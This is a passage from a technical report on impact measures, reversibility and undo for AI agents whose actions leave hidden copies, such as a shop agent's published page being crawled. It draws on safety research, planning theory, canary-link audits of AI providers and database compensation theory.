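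Even then, the copy barely affects the result of the formula as printed when there are many other variables, because the formula compares the probabilities of complete lists. Adding ten unrelated yes-or-no variables, each with even odds, makes every list 1,024 times less likely, and $R$ falls to about 0.0005. Armstrong and Levinstein say that softer versions of the formula could also work, and one of these solves the problem by adding up the absolute differences over all lists and halving the total, which gives 0.488 again. Naiff and Goel restate the measure as the largest difference on any single variable, averaged over chance. This version can make the penalty too large. If the two worlds use separate chance events, at least one of the ten unrelated variables differs with probability $1-2^{-10}\approx0.999$, so the penalty is close to its maximum whatever the agent does.

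The second measure asks how much the news that the agent is running should change anyone's expectations:

$$R=\max_{u'\in\mathcal U,\;\mathcal S\subset\mathcal F}\left|\mathbb E(u'\mid\mathcal S\cup X)-\mathbb E(u'\mid\mathcal S\cup\neg X)\right|$$

Here $\mathcal U$ is a set of utility functions meant to cover roughly everything people care about, and $\mathcal S$ is any selection from a large set of facts $\mathcal F$. This measure can account for the customer whose address the agent published, because her interests belong in $\mathcal U$ whether or not they affect the agent's abilities. But the formula uses the worst combination of facts, however unlikely it is. Conditional on the man threatening her searching the archive on Tuesday, the agent's existence makes a large difference to her. An archived copy therefore gets a high penalty even if he will almost certainly never look.

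The third measure treats an effect as small if nobody could later detect it. Armstrong and Levinstein compare this to a nineteenth-century Londoner who left no record and so probably had little impact. They imagine an ideal reasoner that receives a random share $\rho$ of all the evidence available at some later time, perhaps fifty years on. The measure is the smallest $\rho$ at which the reasoner can expect the evidence to favor one hypothesis over the other by more than ten to one. A larger $\rho$ means a smaller impact, so a designer would have to penalize $1-\rho$, although the paper uses $\rho$ itself as the penalty $R$.

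A crawled page does count as impact here. Suppose the crawler's database entry is the only trace, and the same wrong price would have appeared there without the agent with probability 0.001. Finding the entry favors the agent's existence by 488 to 1, and the reasoner needs to see about 4% of all records for the expected ratio to exceed ten. If only the agent could have produced the entry, seeing any share of the records above zero is enough. However, the server's log is equally good evidence, and it makes no difference whether anyone read the copy. In fifty years, an archived page may be easy to find, while few records may show that a customer moved house because of it.

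An agent that must remain undetectable can't do much useful work, so Armstrong and Levinstein suggest exempting its intended output. The agent then compares worlds in which the same message went out, whether or not the agent wrote it. If the message is a web page, the crawler copies it in both worlds, so the copy doesn't add to the penalty. They warn that the exemption does not make the message safe. For an agent whose job is to publish pages, most of the risk comes from the message.

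### The bucket of water

*Reversible changes* (Armstrong, 2019) argues that even a cleverer description could not leave out the harmless traces without any information about what people value. In its example, a robot taking the fastest route across a shallow pool kicks a bucket of water into it. The water in the bucket has a slightly different balance of salts from the water in the pool. If the owner needs only a bucketful of water, the robot can refill the bucket from the pool. If the owner has balanced the salts for an industrial process, reversing the kick takes a lot of work. If the water comes from the last bath that the owner's husband took before he died, nothing can reverse the kick.

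Always sparing the bucket doesn't solve the problem either. Armstrong pointed out that almost any action does irreparable damage by the standards of some possible preference, so a robot that avoided all such damage would never act. The robot should also sometimes kick the bucket over, and only human preferences determine when.

Turner replied that attainable utility would make the robot walk around the bucket anyway, because kicking it affects most goals, and that leaving a bucket alone carries no real risk. Turner saw no need to decide whether molecules count, and argues in *World State is the Wrong Abstraction for Impact* against measuring impact by changes in the world. Krakovna thought this missed the main objection, which is that a measure without information about preferences may give the same penalty for kicking a worthless bucket and a precious one.

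Two other commenters tried to draw the distinction without relying on anyone's preferences. Michael Cohen suggested that for most goals, losing the contents is about as bad as having to make them again, so an expensive mixture would get a larger penalty than a cheap one. This separates the industrial water from ordinary water, but it does not protect the bath water, which has hardly any economic use. It also doesn't help much with copies, because if an archive refuses removal requests, a harmless price is as hard to remove as a home address.

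Donald Hobson proposed looking further ahead. If the bucket's contents will later go into a nuclear reactor that explodes when the salts are wrong, a small difference now becomes a huge one. Hobson considered a rule that the robot should not knowingly affect large amounts of energy. This makes sense for explosions, but information can do great harm with very little energy. For example, a man who drives to an address he found in an archive to hurt someone uses no more fuel than a customer driving to the shop.

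By the end of the exchange, Armstrong and Krakovna largely agreed that an impact measure needs some information about human preferences, but not a complete account of human values. Armstrong's reason was that people with very different values can still agree on what counts as a small impact. Krakovna suggested that an agent could infer some preferences from the state in which it finds the world. If a vase is on a table, for example, somebody probably wanted it there intact. This works less well for copies, because if a page doesn't exist yet, nobody has arranged for it to stay uncopied.

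In her AXRP interview, Krakovna said that a useful measure which ignores human values is probably impossible. She wanted the description of states to be as coarse as possible while still capturing every difference that matters to the human reward function. By that rule, a designer could treat two states as the same if they differed only in whether an old price list had been archived, but not if they differed in whether a customer's address had been copied. The description would also have to record who holds the address, since a copy in the customer's own browser does her no harm. Even an agent that found the copy might not know whether it was harmful. Saisubramanian and colleagues distinguish observing an effect from recognizing it as undesirable, as when a robot sees the scratch it has left on a wall but doesn't know that anyone minds.

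### What other agents have seen

A copy usually matters because somebody learns something from it. *Epistemic Side Effects* (Klassen, Alamdari and McIlraith, 2023) defines an epistemic effect as a change that actions cause in what agents, human or machine, know or believe. It is a side effect if it is not explicitly part of the acting agent's objective. When a shop publishes prices to inform its customers, a customer learning the correct price is not a side effect, but a customer learning another customer's address is.

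The change can be for the worse in several ways. A wrong price creates a false belief, and moving things without telling anyone creates ignorance. A true belief can also do harm, as the address does. Klassen and colleagues count only true beliefs as knowledge, so an agent can change what people know without changing what they believe. Suppose a customer sees the wrong price for the bicycle on the shop's page on Monday morning. Her belief that the shop is advertising that price is true until the agent deletes the page at noon, and false afterwards. Undoing the action by deleting the page therefore has its own epistemic effect on everyone who saw it.

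A crawler's database also changes when it copies the page, though it may be a stretch to say the crawler believes anything. *Architecting Trust in Artificial Epistemic Agents* (2026) notes a similar dispute about whether AI agents can reflect on their beliefs, and argues that their effect on people and other agents is what matters for safety. On that view, the database matters because of the answers people later get from it.

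Klassen and colleagues build on Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, where an agent receives extra reward for leaving the world in a state that is good for others. The agent doesn't need to know who the others are. It has a probability distribution over value functions, each of which gives the reward that somebody can expect from a given state. That approach assumed that everyone sees the full state. When people see only part of it, what they do next depends on what they have observed, so the value function needs a second input. For an agent (the "robot") that finishes its task before a person acts, the new reward is

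$$r'=\begin{cases}\alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1}) & \text{if } s_{t+1} \text{ is not terminal}\\[4pt] \alpha_1\, r(s_t,a_t,s_{t+1})+\gamma\,\alpha_2\,\mathbb E_{V\sim P}\left[V(h,s_{t+1})\right] & \text{if it is}\end{cases}$$

The history $h$ is the sequence of observations the person made while the robot was working. $V(h,s)$ is the reward the person can expect after that history when the world is in state $s$, and $P$ gives the probability that the person has value function $V$. The robot's own reward has weight $\alpha_1$, and the person's expected future reward has weight $\alpha_2$.

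This history-state value function suits hidden copies well because it separates copies that someone has read from copies that someone may still find. An unread page in an archive is part of $s$, and it lowers the customer's prospects to the extent that the wrong person might come across it. Once he has read it, the address is also part of his history. Deleting the page can improve $s$, but it can't remove anything from $h$. (In this report's terms, the full state would include his memory as well. Klassen and colleagues keep it separate.)

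### Five experiments in a kitchen

Klassen and colleagues tested the reward in a small simulated kitchen. A robot cooks a meal and leaves, then a person comes in to do something else. The robot and the person each lose 1 point per action. The person can't see into closed cupboards or watch the robot work.

In the first three experiments, the robot takes utensils from a corner cupboard and dishes from the right-hand one, and can put them back in either. The person expects to find everything where it was. The robot considers it equally likely that the person will want the dishes or the utensils. In the fourth, the floor is wet, and the robot would knock over the warning sign if it took the shortest path. In the fifth, the robot can leave a cupboard open with expired food inside, which the person would eat without realizing it has expired.

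The researchers compared their method with an ordinary reward and with a version that wrongly assumes the person sees everything. The table gives the extra points the person lost.

| Experiment | Ordinary reward | Person assumed to see everything | Klassen and colleagues' reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: wants the dishes | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B: wants the utensils | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| C: wants the dishes, checks only one cupboard | could not finish | 0 | 0 |
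| D: wet floor | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| E: expired food | 8 | 8 | 0 |

With the ordinary reward, the robot put everything in the corner cupboard because that was quickest. With the version that assumed full sight, it put everything in the right-hand cupboard, where a person who knew the items' location could reach them in fewer steps. Only the new reward made the robot return each item to its original place, and it lost 4 points by doing so. It also lost 2 points by walking around the sign and took an extra step to close the cupboard.

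These results depend on how much weight the robot gives to the person's losses. The weights were $\alpha_1 = 1$ and $\alpha_2 = 4.01$. In the first two experiments, if the robot leaves everything in the corner cupboard, the person loses either 7 points or nothing with equal probability, an average loss of 3.5. The robot would lose 4 points by putting everything back, so with equal weights it would leave everything in the cupboard.

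The kitchen experiments show that the reward can prevent harm from false beliefs, as with the fallen sign, and from true ones, as with the expired food. However, their conditions were very different from the web. The robot saw the full state, and the researchers wrote the person's possible policies by hand and gave the robot a distribution over them. The person also couldn't watch the robot, so the history $h$ was empty when the robot left, and nobody had seen anything that the robot later put right. Closing the cupboard worked because the person had not yet looked inside. The experiments did not test closing it after the person had seen the food, which would have been like deleting a page after the crawler's visit.

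The robot also receives the extra reward only at the end of its task, but a shop's agent may run for years. *Be Considerate* includes a version for agents that act at the same time, which adds a share of the others' expected reward at every step. The robot would then receive its penalty when the harm occurs, if it can estimate what the others are experiencing.

### One address, two copies

Suppose the shop's agent publishes a customer's review containing her home address and deletes the page three hours later. One copy sits in an archive that nobody will ever open. A man who has been threatening her finds another copy through a search engine, and she has to move house, which we set at a loss of 200 points. With both weights at 1 and no discounting, the method of Klassen and colleagues assigns a loss of 0 to the first copy and 200 to the second. In the four-state model used earlier, relative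 reachability gives either copy a penalty of 0.45, and a coarse variable for "a copy exists" also treats them alike. People would care about the difference in $h$ here, which the other two measures leave out.

Before publishing, though, the agent doesn't know which kind of copy it will cause. Let $p$ be the probability that a copy, if one exists, leads the man to her. The expected loss is $0.488\times200\times p=97.6\,p$. If the page earns 1 point, the agent should publish it only when $p$ is below about 0.01. It would publish at one in a thousand and refuse at one in twenty, even though the page and its observations are the same in both cases. The decision therefore depends on the agent's model of a reader it has never heard of.

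A cautious designer could use the worst-case reward from *Be Considerate*, which is based on only the least favorable value function that has any chance of being correct. The agent would then protect the customer even if $p$ were one in a million. But somebody could misuse almost any page, so the agent would publish very little.

Averaging over readers has the opposite fault, because one person's gain can hide another's loss. Suppose $P$ gives half its probability to shoppers who would gain 10 points from the page and half to a customer who would lose 8. Klassen and colleagues suggest capping the average at its initial level, so that an agent can't earn extra reward by doing favors. Here the average rises by 1 point, the cap reduces that change to zero, and the result shows no sign of the customer's loss. *Be Considerate* caps each value function before averaging, so the average falls by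 4 points. That order seems clearly better for a page with many readers.

Designers can also give people separate weights. *Being Considerate as a Pathway Towards Pluralistic Alignment for Agentic AI* (Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent whose shortest path crosses Alice's flowers, which would make her lose 20 points. The agent walks around the garden if Alice's weight is 1, but gives up 50 points to build a fence if her weight is 10, and the fence forces another person, Bob, to take a longer way too. A high weight for the shop's customer would make the agent more careful with her address, but would leave everyone else somewhat worse off. The designer would also have to know that she needs protection.

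Klassen and colleagues leave open where the distribution over value functions should come from. They suggest inferring it from people's behavior or asking a language model what people would believe in a given situation. *A formal definition and meta-model for a machine theory of mind* (2026) states that this kind of reasoning can never be certain, because nobody can observe another's mental states directly. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) cites research in which language-model agents without extra aids for structured reasoning often failed to work out when and how to consider others' beliefs. The shop's agent would have an even harder task, because it would first have to think of the reader.

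Measures based on detail have an advantage here. If the man is missing from the agent's model, the reward of Klassen and colleagues assigns no loss to the copy he reads, but a measure that counts every copy still includes it. The *low impact* page raises the same worry about counting only foreseeable effects, since an agent might then release poisons as long as it didn't know who would get hurt. Measures based on detail also count false beliefs that have no bad consequences. Klassen and colleagues concede that their reward has no direct way to penalize these, though some people think a false belief is bad in itself. The drawback of measures based on detail is that the agent also has to treat server logs and forgotten archives as damage.

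The two approaches could be combined. The *low impact* page suggests that a measure that can't tell good effects from bad ones could still sort a plan's effects by size and show the large ones to a human operator. Before publishing a page, the shop's agent could list the crawlers and archives likely to copy it, and the owner could decide which readers matter. The owner might remember that one customer had asked the shop to keep her address private, which the agent could not have learned from the list.

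## Can an agent tell whether its undo worked if it cannot see the copies?

Suppose the shop's agent deletes the bicycle page in two possible worlds, one where a crawler has copied the page and one where no crawler ever came. The agent takes the same actions in both worlds and receives the same replies, ending with "not found", so its record of actions and observations, the history $h$, is identical. A measure that takes only the history as input is a function $m(h)$, so it gives both worlds the same score. A larger neural network, a longer memory or a closer inspection of the website does not change this as long as the two records stay identical.

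At least one of the scores must then be wrong. Relative reachability, computed from the full state, gives a loss of 0.45 with a copy and 0 without one. Any single number the agent uses for both worlds will be off by at least 0.225 in one of them.

An agent that knows how often crawlers visit can estimate more accurately, on average, whether a copy exists. A page that was up for a minute and a page that was up for a year both return "not found" after deletion, but the agent can infer that the second was far more likely to be copied. It has to learn the crawl rate from an outside source, because its own deletions look the same whether or not a copy exists. If two cases have the same history and only one left a copy, the agent needs a new observation that can differ between them, such as a search result.

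### Five steps online and a search that finds nothing

In the four-state model used earlier, a crawler copies a live page with probability 0.2 per step. If the page stays up for five steps, the probability of a copy is $1-0.8^5\approx0.67$, and deleting the page leaves it at 0.67. The agent now searches the web for the wrong price. Suppose that the search finds an existing copy half the time and never reports one that doesn't exist. If it finds nothing, the updated probability is

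$$P(\text{copy}\mid\text{nothing found})=\frac{0.67\times0.5}{0.67\times0.5+0.33\times1}\approx0.51$$

The search has made it less likely that a copy exists, but one is still slightly more likely than not. An agent that averages the relative reachability penalty over its belief about whether a copy exists would lower the penalty from 0.30 to 0.23.

Whether more searches would help depends on what "half the time" means. Perhaps each search has a fresh chance of finding any copy, as when the agent tries several search engines whose coverage is unrelated. Or perhaps half of all copies are on private laptops that no search engine covers, so that the search always finds the other half and never finds these. After one failed search the two cases give the same probability, but after that they separate:

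| Failed searches | Fresh chance each time | Half of all copies unfindable |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 1 | 0.51 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.34 | 0.51 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.51 |
| 8 | 0.008 | 0.51 |

An agent that runs the same query eight times and treats the results as independent will be almost certain that no copy exists, although the odds are about even.

The calculation also assumes that every page has the same chance of being copied at each step. Suppose half of all pages are never visited and the other half are copied with probability 0.4 per step. The chance of a copy in the first step is still 0.2, but after five steps it is only 0.46, because most pages not copied early on are ones that no crawler visits. A failed search then lowers it to 0.30. An agent that knew only the first-step figure could not tell whether 0.51 or 0.30 was right. The server's log would help, since many crawlers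 identify themselves when they request a page, but it doesn't show whether a crawler kept the page or whether others copied it from a cache.

A match does not prove that a copy exists, because a rival may have listed the bicycle at the same price by coincidence. If the search turned up a false match one time in ten when no copy existed, a match would raise the probability that a copy exists from 0.67 to 0.91.

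If a penalty depends on the agent's belief, an agent with accurate probabilities cannot lower its average penalty by searching for copies. The search finds a copy with probability 0.34, which raises the penalty to 0.45, and otherwise lowers it to 0.23, so the average stays at 0.30. But an agent that wrongly believes its search finds 90% of copies would drop to a penalty of about 0.08 after finding nothing, which would reduce its average to 0.20. An agent that overrated the search tool on Common Crawl's website would have benefited in this way, because the tool showed no captures for publishers whose articles were still in the archives.

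Even an accurate search is useful only if its result could change what the agent does next. Suppose that publishing a correction carries a penalty of 3 points and leaving a copy uncorrected carries a penalty of 8. The agent should publish the correction whenever the probability of a copy is above $3/8=0.375$. If the probability starts at 0.67, the agent should still publish after one failed search, so a single search is wasted effort. After two independent failures the probability is 0.34 and the agent can skip the correction. On average, the option of searching twice reduces the penalty by about 0.14 points, before subtracting any penalty for the searches.

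*Rollout Heuristics for Online Stochastic Contingent Planning* (Blumenthal and Shani, 2023) points out that a planner can't properly judge how much missing information matters if it evaluates actions by assuming one particular state. The paper's method simulates actions on a set of possible states together and removes the states that don't fit each simulated observation. For the shop, the set would have to include both the clean state and the deleted-but-copied state.

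### Canary links

A canary is a unique link or fake password planted in a text, which nobody should use unless they got it from there. It gives the agent a new, indirect kind of observation. Blumenthal and Shani model such signals with the example of a robot that can't reliably detect a wall. The robot can see without error whether a green light is on, but the light is only loosely connected with the wall. Similarly, the agent can read a log of visits to a canary link without error, even though a copy may exist that nobody has opened.

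Many customers ask AI providers for zero data retention, under which a provider doesn't routinely store a prompt once it has answered. Customers can't tell from the answer whether a provider honored the request. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that in 2026 researchers at the security company Dragos seeded two million prompts with canaries to learn what happens to prompts sent to AI models. They found three breached providers, stolen prompts and ignored retention settings.

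Researchers put a unique link and a set of fake keys to an empty Amazon cloud account in each prompt they sent, so any use of a link or key identified the prompt it came from, according to *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026), a digest on the news site anoni.net. The site's Chinese edition, *OpenRouter 背後推論供應商的資料處理事件* (2026), adds that the three breached providers learned of the breaches only when the researchers told them. In one case, the intruders took every request that the researchers had sent during several short periods, and somebody tested some of the keys within hours. In the other two, some of the stolen prompts had been marked for zero retention. Separately, a Chinese AI lab's systems had extracted links from more than half of the prompts sent to its models, and from about two thirds of those marked for no data collection or zero retention.

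Reuters reported on 26 November that unidentified parties had opened links sent to models of the Chinese company MiniMax, although the senders had asked MiniMax not to retain their data (Le Monde Informatique, *MiniMax visé par des soupçons d'exposition de données*, 2026). MiniMax had explained two days earlier that its security monitoring had copied links from some forwarded requests into a log and automatically visited some of them, including links from zero-retention requests. Apart from the visits to the links, MiniMax found no sign in the requests it checked that prompts or answers had reached third parties.

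A visited link shows only that some system had the link. That system may not have had the rest of the prompt, and perhaps no person read any of it. An attempt to log in with a fake key is less likely to be innocent, though some tools that search for leaked keys also test whether they work.

An unvisited link proves even less. *OpenRouter, 미니맥스 프롬프트를 제3자가 읽은 정황에 ZDR 표시 뗐다* (송, 2026) reports that visitors opened the test links 40 to 130 hours after the researchers sent them. Someone who checked after a day would have found no visits and might have concluded that nobody had kept the prompts. Suppose the shop's agent had planted a canary in the bicycle page and that one copy in ten leads to a visit within a week. A week without a visit would lower the probability that a copy exists only from 0.67 to 0.65.

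MiniMax then switched off the monitoring on the routes it had confirmed and deleted the links from its log. Outsiders could not check this undo operation either, because the canaries would not trigger if the links were gone or if a copy of the log survived and nobody used it.

Canaries seem better suited to estimating how often a kind of system keeps copies than to confirming that one particular copy has gone. OpenRouter, a service that passes requests on to many model providers, used canary results this way. *Data Processing Incidents on Inference Providers* (2026) announced that OpenRouter had removed three providers and had stopped listing 125 access points as zero-retention, some only as a precaution. OpenRouter also plans to run similar tests continuously. Such tests could give an agent prior knowledge about copying that its own deletions can't supply, though the true rate of copying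 may be much higher than the canaries suggest.

The shop's agent has to plant a canary before it publishes the page, so it can't decide to add one at noon on Monday. If it gives every visitor a different link, a later visit to one of those links will also reveal which request led to the copy. But a price-comparison site that extracts only the price wouldn't copy the link, so the agent would never learn of that copy.

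### What learned measures see

The measures discussed so far need a model of the environment, or at least a designer who knows which facts to put in it. Some researchers have instead trained agents to estimate reversibility from experience. A robot that learns by trial and error usually needs a person to put it back at the start after each attempt. In *Leave no Trace* (2017), Benjamin Eysenbach, Shixiang Gu and colleagues addressed this problem with an agent that learned a second policy for returning to the start, alongside the policy for its task.

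The reset policy earned reward for reaching states like the agent's usual starting states. Its value function $Q_{\text{reset}}(s,a)$ estimated how well the agent could return to such states after taking action $a$ in state $s$. When the estimate fell below a threshold, the agent stopped its attempt and the reset policy took over. The researchers tested this on simulated robots, including a runner and a walker near a cliff and an arm that had to insert a peg. The method needed far fewer manual resets than ordinary training, and stopping early reduced the number of actions that led to states the agent could not return from.

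In these simulations, a robot that had fallen off a cliff could register that it was at the bottom. To see what happens when the damage is hidden, suppose that the shop's reset policy gets one point for each step that ends with no page on the site, with a discount factor of 0.9. Publishing earns nothing in the first step, but the agent can delete the page in the next and collect a point per step from then on, so

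$$Q_{\text{reset}}(\text{no page},\text{publish})=0.9\times\frac{1}{1-0.9}=9$$

If the reward instead required the clean state, the agent could return to it only if the crawler missed the page, and the value would be $0.8\times9=7.2$. A threshold of 8 would then stop the agent from publishing. With the visible reward, the value stays at 9 however many copies exist, so the agent publishes.

Eysenbach and colleagues trained several estimates of the value and treated disagreement among them as a sign that the agent was in unfamiliar territory. This is a sensible safeguard against inexperience, but it doesn't help with hidden copies because all the estimates are trained on the same visible returns. With more practice, they will agree more closely on a value of 9.

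Nathan Grinsztajn, Johan Ferret and colleagues removed the need to define a starting state. In *There Is No Turning Back* (2021), they trained a neural network to predict which of two observations from the same run came first. A whole vase always comes before the same vase broken, but a door can be open before or after it is closed. The network outputs the probability that one observation came before the other, which the paper calls precedence. A value close to 1 for the states before and after an action suggests that the action is irreversible, while a value near 0.5 suggests that the agent can go back. Training needs no human labels, because the recording already contains the order.

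The researchers used precedence to discourage irreversible actions during exploration and to block them during control. Their agents learned to balance a pole on a cart without the usual reward, and crossed a board without trampling its grass. In Sokoban, a puzzle in which pushing a box into a corner can make a level unsolvable, the exploration penalty helped the agent learn. These were good results for a method given no information about vases, grass or boxes in advance. But trampled grass and a stuck box remain in view, so the network always had visible evidence to compare.

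Suppose the shop's agent repeatedly publishes and deletes pages. Its observations alternate between "page" and "no page", and in a long run each comes before the other about half the time. The network therefore outputs 0.5, and the agent treats publishing as reversible. If the network were trained on the full state, including the copy, it would learn that the clean state always comes before the deleted-copied state, and its output for that pair would approach 1. It would then detect the copy without any label marking copies as important, which the reset policy could not do.

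Giving the network more information can cause the opposite error. If each screenshot of the website includes the date, the network can put any two of them in order, and every action looks irreversible. The same happens if the network receives the whole history, because a longer history always comes after a shorter one. A designer who wants the method to react to copies and ignore dates has to include the copies in the input and leave out the dates, but can't include copies that are hidden.

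### Reverse plans for an unknown state

In planning theory, a designer can include the copy in the model even if the agent never observes it. The definition of reversibility given earlier requires a single reverse plan that works from every state in a chosen set. If the set contains every possible state, the action is universally uniformly reversible, the strongest notion Faber and colleagues consider.

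Few actions that overwrite something meet this standard. Suppose an action sets the bicycle's price to 450 euros whatever it was before. The resulting page is the same whether the old price was 900 or 800, so no single plan can restore both. More generally, an action can be universally uniformly reversible only if its precondition, the list of facts that must hold before the agent can take it, covers every fact it changes. "Change the price from 900 to 450" can pass this test because it requires the old price to be 900. The rule also makes reversibility easier to check, since a program looking for a reverse plan can ignore all facts outside the precondition.

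A weaker standard allows a different reverse plan for each state. Jeanette Daum, Álvaro Torralba and colleagues studied this standard in *Practical Undoability Checking via Contingent Planning* (2016), asking whether an agent can always undo an action, whatever state it took the action in. Checking each state separately would take too long, so they gave the whole set to a contingent planner, a program whose plans branch depending on what the agent observes. They also tested whether the agent could always reach a state at least as good as the original, which is closer to compensation than to exact restoration.

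A branching plan helps only if the agent can observe what it branches on. Brafman and Shani (2014), in *Replanning in Domains with Partial Information and Sensing Actions*, describe an agent that does not know its state and instead keeps a belief state, the set of states that could be true, without probabilities. After each action, the agent keeps only the states that would have produced what it observed. It can be certain it has reached its goal only when the goal holds in every remaining state.

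The running example is a four-by-four grid with two hidden monsters, each of which can be in one of two squares, so the agent starts with four possible worlds. The agent can't see the monsters, but it can smell one from any neighboring square. It can't tell from a smell which neighboring square the monster is in, so it may have to smell from several places before it knows which way is safe.

The shop's agent has no equivalent of the smell. After it deletes the page, its belief state contains the clean state and the deleted-copied state. Brafman and Shani's planner picks one state from the set, assumes the agent will observe whatever that state would produce, and searches for a plan after which the agent knows the goal holds. Suppose the planner picks the clean state and the goal is that no copy exists. The goal already holds in that state, but no available action would rule out the deleted-copied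 state, so the planner finds no plan and reports failure, even if no crawler ever came.

The agent would not need to see whether a copy exists if it had an action that worked either way. Suppose an archive honors every removal request, and a request for a page it doesn't hold has no effect. The agent can then send a request without knowing whether the archive copied the page, and afterwards it knows that the archive has no copy. Revoking a leaked password is useful for much the same reason, although it makes any copies harmless instead of removing them.

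### A guarantee with a variable missing

Canonaco and colleagues add costs to the distinction between weak reversal, which may succeed, and strong reversal, which a policy guarantees. Suppose an action taken in state $s$ has several possible outcomes $s'$, and let $\rho$ stand for any complete path from $s'$ back to $s$ that the reverse policy allows. The action is reversible within a budget $k$ in the weak or the strong sense if some suitable policy satisfies

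$$\text{weak: }\max_{s'}\min_{\rho}\,\text{cost}(\rho)\le k\qquad\qquad\text{strong: }\max_{s'}\max_{\rho}\,\text{cost}(\rho)\le k$$

Both versions start from the worst outcome of the original action. The weak version then uses the easiest way back from that outcome, and the strong version uses the hardest.

In the shopping example, reversing an order takes 3 points before the item ships, when the agent can cancel for 1 point, and 12 points afterwards, when it must return the item for 10. The weak budget for placing an order is therefore 12. But in both cases the agent has to find the item again, and the item may sell out before the agent can add it to the cart, forcing another search. This can happen any number of times, so although the agent will eventually succeed, no finite budget covers the worst case. Adding an item to the cart has a strong budget of 1.

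The missing bound may be less alarming than it sounds. The paper does not calculate an average because its model contains no probabilities. If each attempt to add the item had a 50% chance of succeeding, the agent would need two attempts on average, and the expected cost would be 5 before shipping and 14 after.

A hidden copy is much worse than this kind of loop. When the agent places the order, the seller also receives the customer's address. We can represent this with a variable for whether the seller holds the address, which placing the order sets to "yes". Cancelling the order or returning the item doesn't change it back. The agent then has no way to return to the earlier state, so neither the 3 nor the 12 applies. The agent still goes through the same steps and sees the same messages as before.

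Canonaco and colleagues' proofs show where the guarantee fails. Suppose the shop's model has one variable, whether the page is up. Publishing requires the page to be down, and deletion reverses it at a cost of 1. One of the paper's theorems extends this guarantee to any larger model in which neither the action nor its reverse policy touches a variable outside the action's precondition. All other variables then stay as they were, so the designer can add the weather or the stock of helmets and deletion still restores the earlier state for 1 point.

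A copy is different because publishing can cause it. Once the designer includes that effect, publishing changes a variable outside its precondition, so the theorem no longer applies, and another result in the paper rules out strong universal uniform reversibility. The designer could extend the precondition so that publishing requires that no copy exists. Publishing would then pass this preliminary check, but a planner would still find no way to turn "copy" back into "no copy". The guarantee was correct in the smaller model, but the designer could not have learned from that model that a variable was missing.

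The paper's experiments classify 1,871 actions from standard planning problems. The program found some way to reverse 900 of them, including 383 with a finite strong budget and 506 with guaranteed but unbounded recovery. It certified 158 as irreversible and could not classify the other 813. The problems were all fully observable and the researchers knew every variable, so the results can't show how many of the 383 budgets would still hold in a setting with outside copies.

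A designer can use an incomplete model to reject actions. Canonaco and colleagues describe a quick test that ignores some variables and calculates a lower bound on the cost of undoing an action. Ignoring variables can remove obstacles but cannot add them, so the real cost is at least as high as the bound. If undoing a shipped order costs 12 in a model without the seller's records, a designer with a budget of 5 can reject the order without knowing what the seller keeps. A bound of 3 would not justify approving it. The bound is reliable only if the model includes every way to undo the action, because an overlooked cancellation option could make the real cost lower.

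The agent may not be able to carry out an undo plan even when the designer knows about the copy and has a way to remove it. Suppose the archive ignores half of all removal requests at random and never replies. If the agent could see the archive, it would repeat its request until the copy disappeared, which would be a strong reversal with no worst-case bound, like the order. If it can't see the archive, it doesn't know when to stop. Each request halves the probability that a copy remains, from 0.67 to 0.34 after the first and 0.02 after the fifth, but the probability never reaches zero. In Blumenthal and Shani's model, an agent finishes only when it assigns a total probability of 1 to the goal states, so this agent would keep sending requests forever. If the designer accepts a 1% risk that a copy remains, the agent can stop after seven requests.

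## How do database, concurrency and privacy theory define undo once others have seen an effect?

Planning theorists study whether an agent can get back to an earlier state. Correcting a mistake at an airline or bank is harder, because other customers keep using its records during the correction. Researchers in databases, fault tolerance, concurrency and privacy have therefore defined undo for effects that other people or programs have already seen.

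### Sagas and sound compensation

A database transaction is a group of reads and writes that should take effect completely or not at all. If a transaction fails halfway, the database uses its log to write the old values back. But if a second transaction has already read the new values, the database has to cancel that one too, and then any transaction that relied on its results. Most databases avoid these chains by hiding a transaction's results until it commits, after which the results are permanent.

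Hiding results for hours would keep everyone else waiting. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting a long job, which they call a saga, into short transactions $T_1,\dots,T_n$ that each show their results as soon as they finish. The programmer also writes a compensating transaction $C_i$ for each step that the system may have to reverse. If the saga stops after $j$ steps, the system compensates for them in reverse order, so one of two sequences always runs:

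$$T_1,T_2,\dots,T_n\qquad\text{or}\qquad T_1,\dots,T_j,C_j,\dots,C_1$$

Suppose the shop launches its bicycle in three steps. It publishes the page, emails the price to subscribers and starts an advertisement. If the advertisement fails, the system sends subscribers a correction and deletes the page. This meets the saga's guarantee, even if a crawler copied the page in the meantime. Garcia-Molina and Salem accept that compensation may not restore the earlier state. In their airline example, cancelling a booking subtracts one from the number of reserved seats, because writing back the old number would erase any bookings other customers had made since.

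The guarantee doesn't cover readers, so if one step of a saga has read data from another step running in parallel, the system may compensate the writer without first compensating the reader. The guarantee also depends on every compensation eventually succeeding. If a bug blocks one, the system can neither finish nor cancel the saga. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest providing a backup version of the compensation or having a programmer repair it by hand. An archive that never responded to a removal request could leave the shop's saga stuck indefinitely.

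Korth and colleagues supplied a test that does include readers. Let $T$ be the transaction to undo and $C$ its compensation, and let the database start in state $S$. Write $X(S)$ for the state after $T$, the dependent transactions that read its results, and $C$ have all run. Write $Y(S)$ for a state that the dependent transactions could have produced from $S$ on their own. The compensation is sound if, for some such $Y$,

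$$X(S)=Y(S)$$

For example, suppose the shop has 10 bicycles in stock and the agent records a delivery of 2 that never came. A colleague adds a real delivery of 5, and the agent then corrects its error by subtracting 2. The recorded stock goes from 10 to 12, then 17, then 15. Without the error and correction, it would have gone from 10 to 15, so the compensation is sound.

Now suppose a rival sells the same bicycle for 850 euros and uses a program that matches any lower price. The agent publishes its page with a wrong price of 450 euros, the program lowers the rival's price to 450, and the agent deletes the page. The rival's price is still 450, but it would be 850 if the agent had never published the page. The compensation is therefore unsound, even though the deletion worked.

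Korth and colleagues prove that compensation is sound if each of its operations commutes with each operation of the dependents, meaning that the two operations give the same result in either order. For example, subtracting 2 commutes with adding 5, but deleting a page doesn't commute with reading it, because a program gets a price from the page only if it reads it before the deletion.

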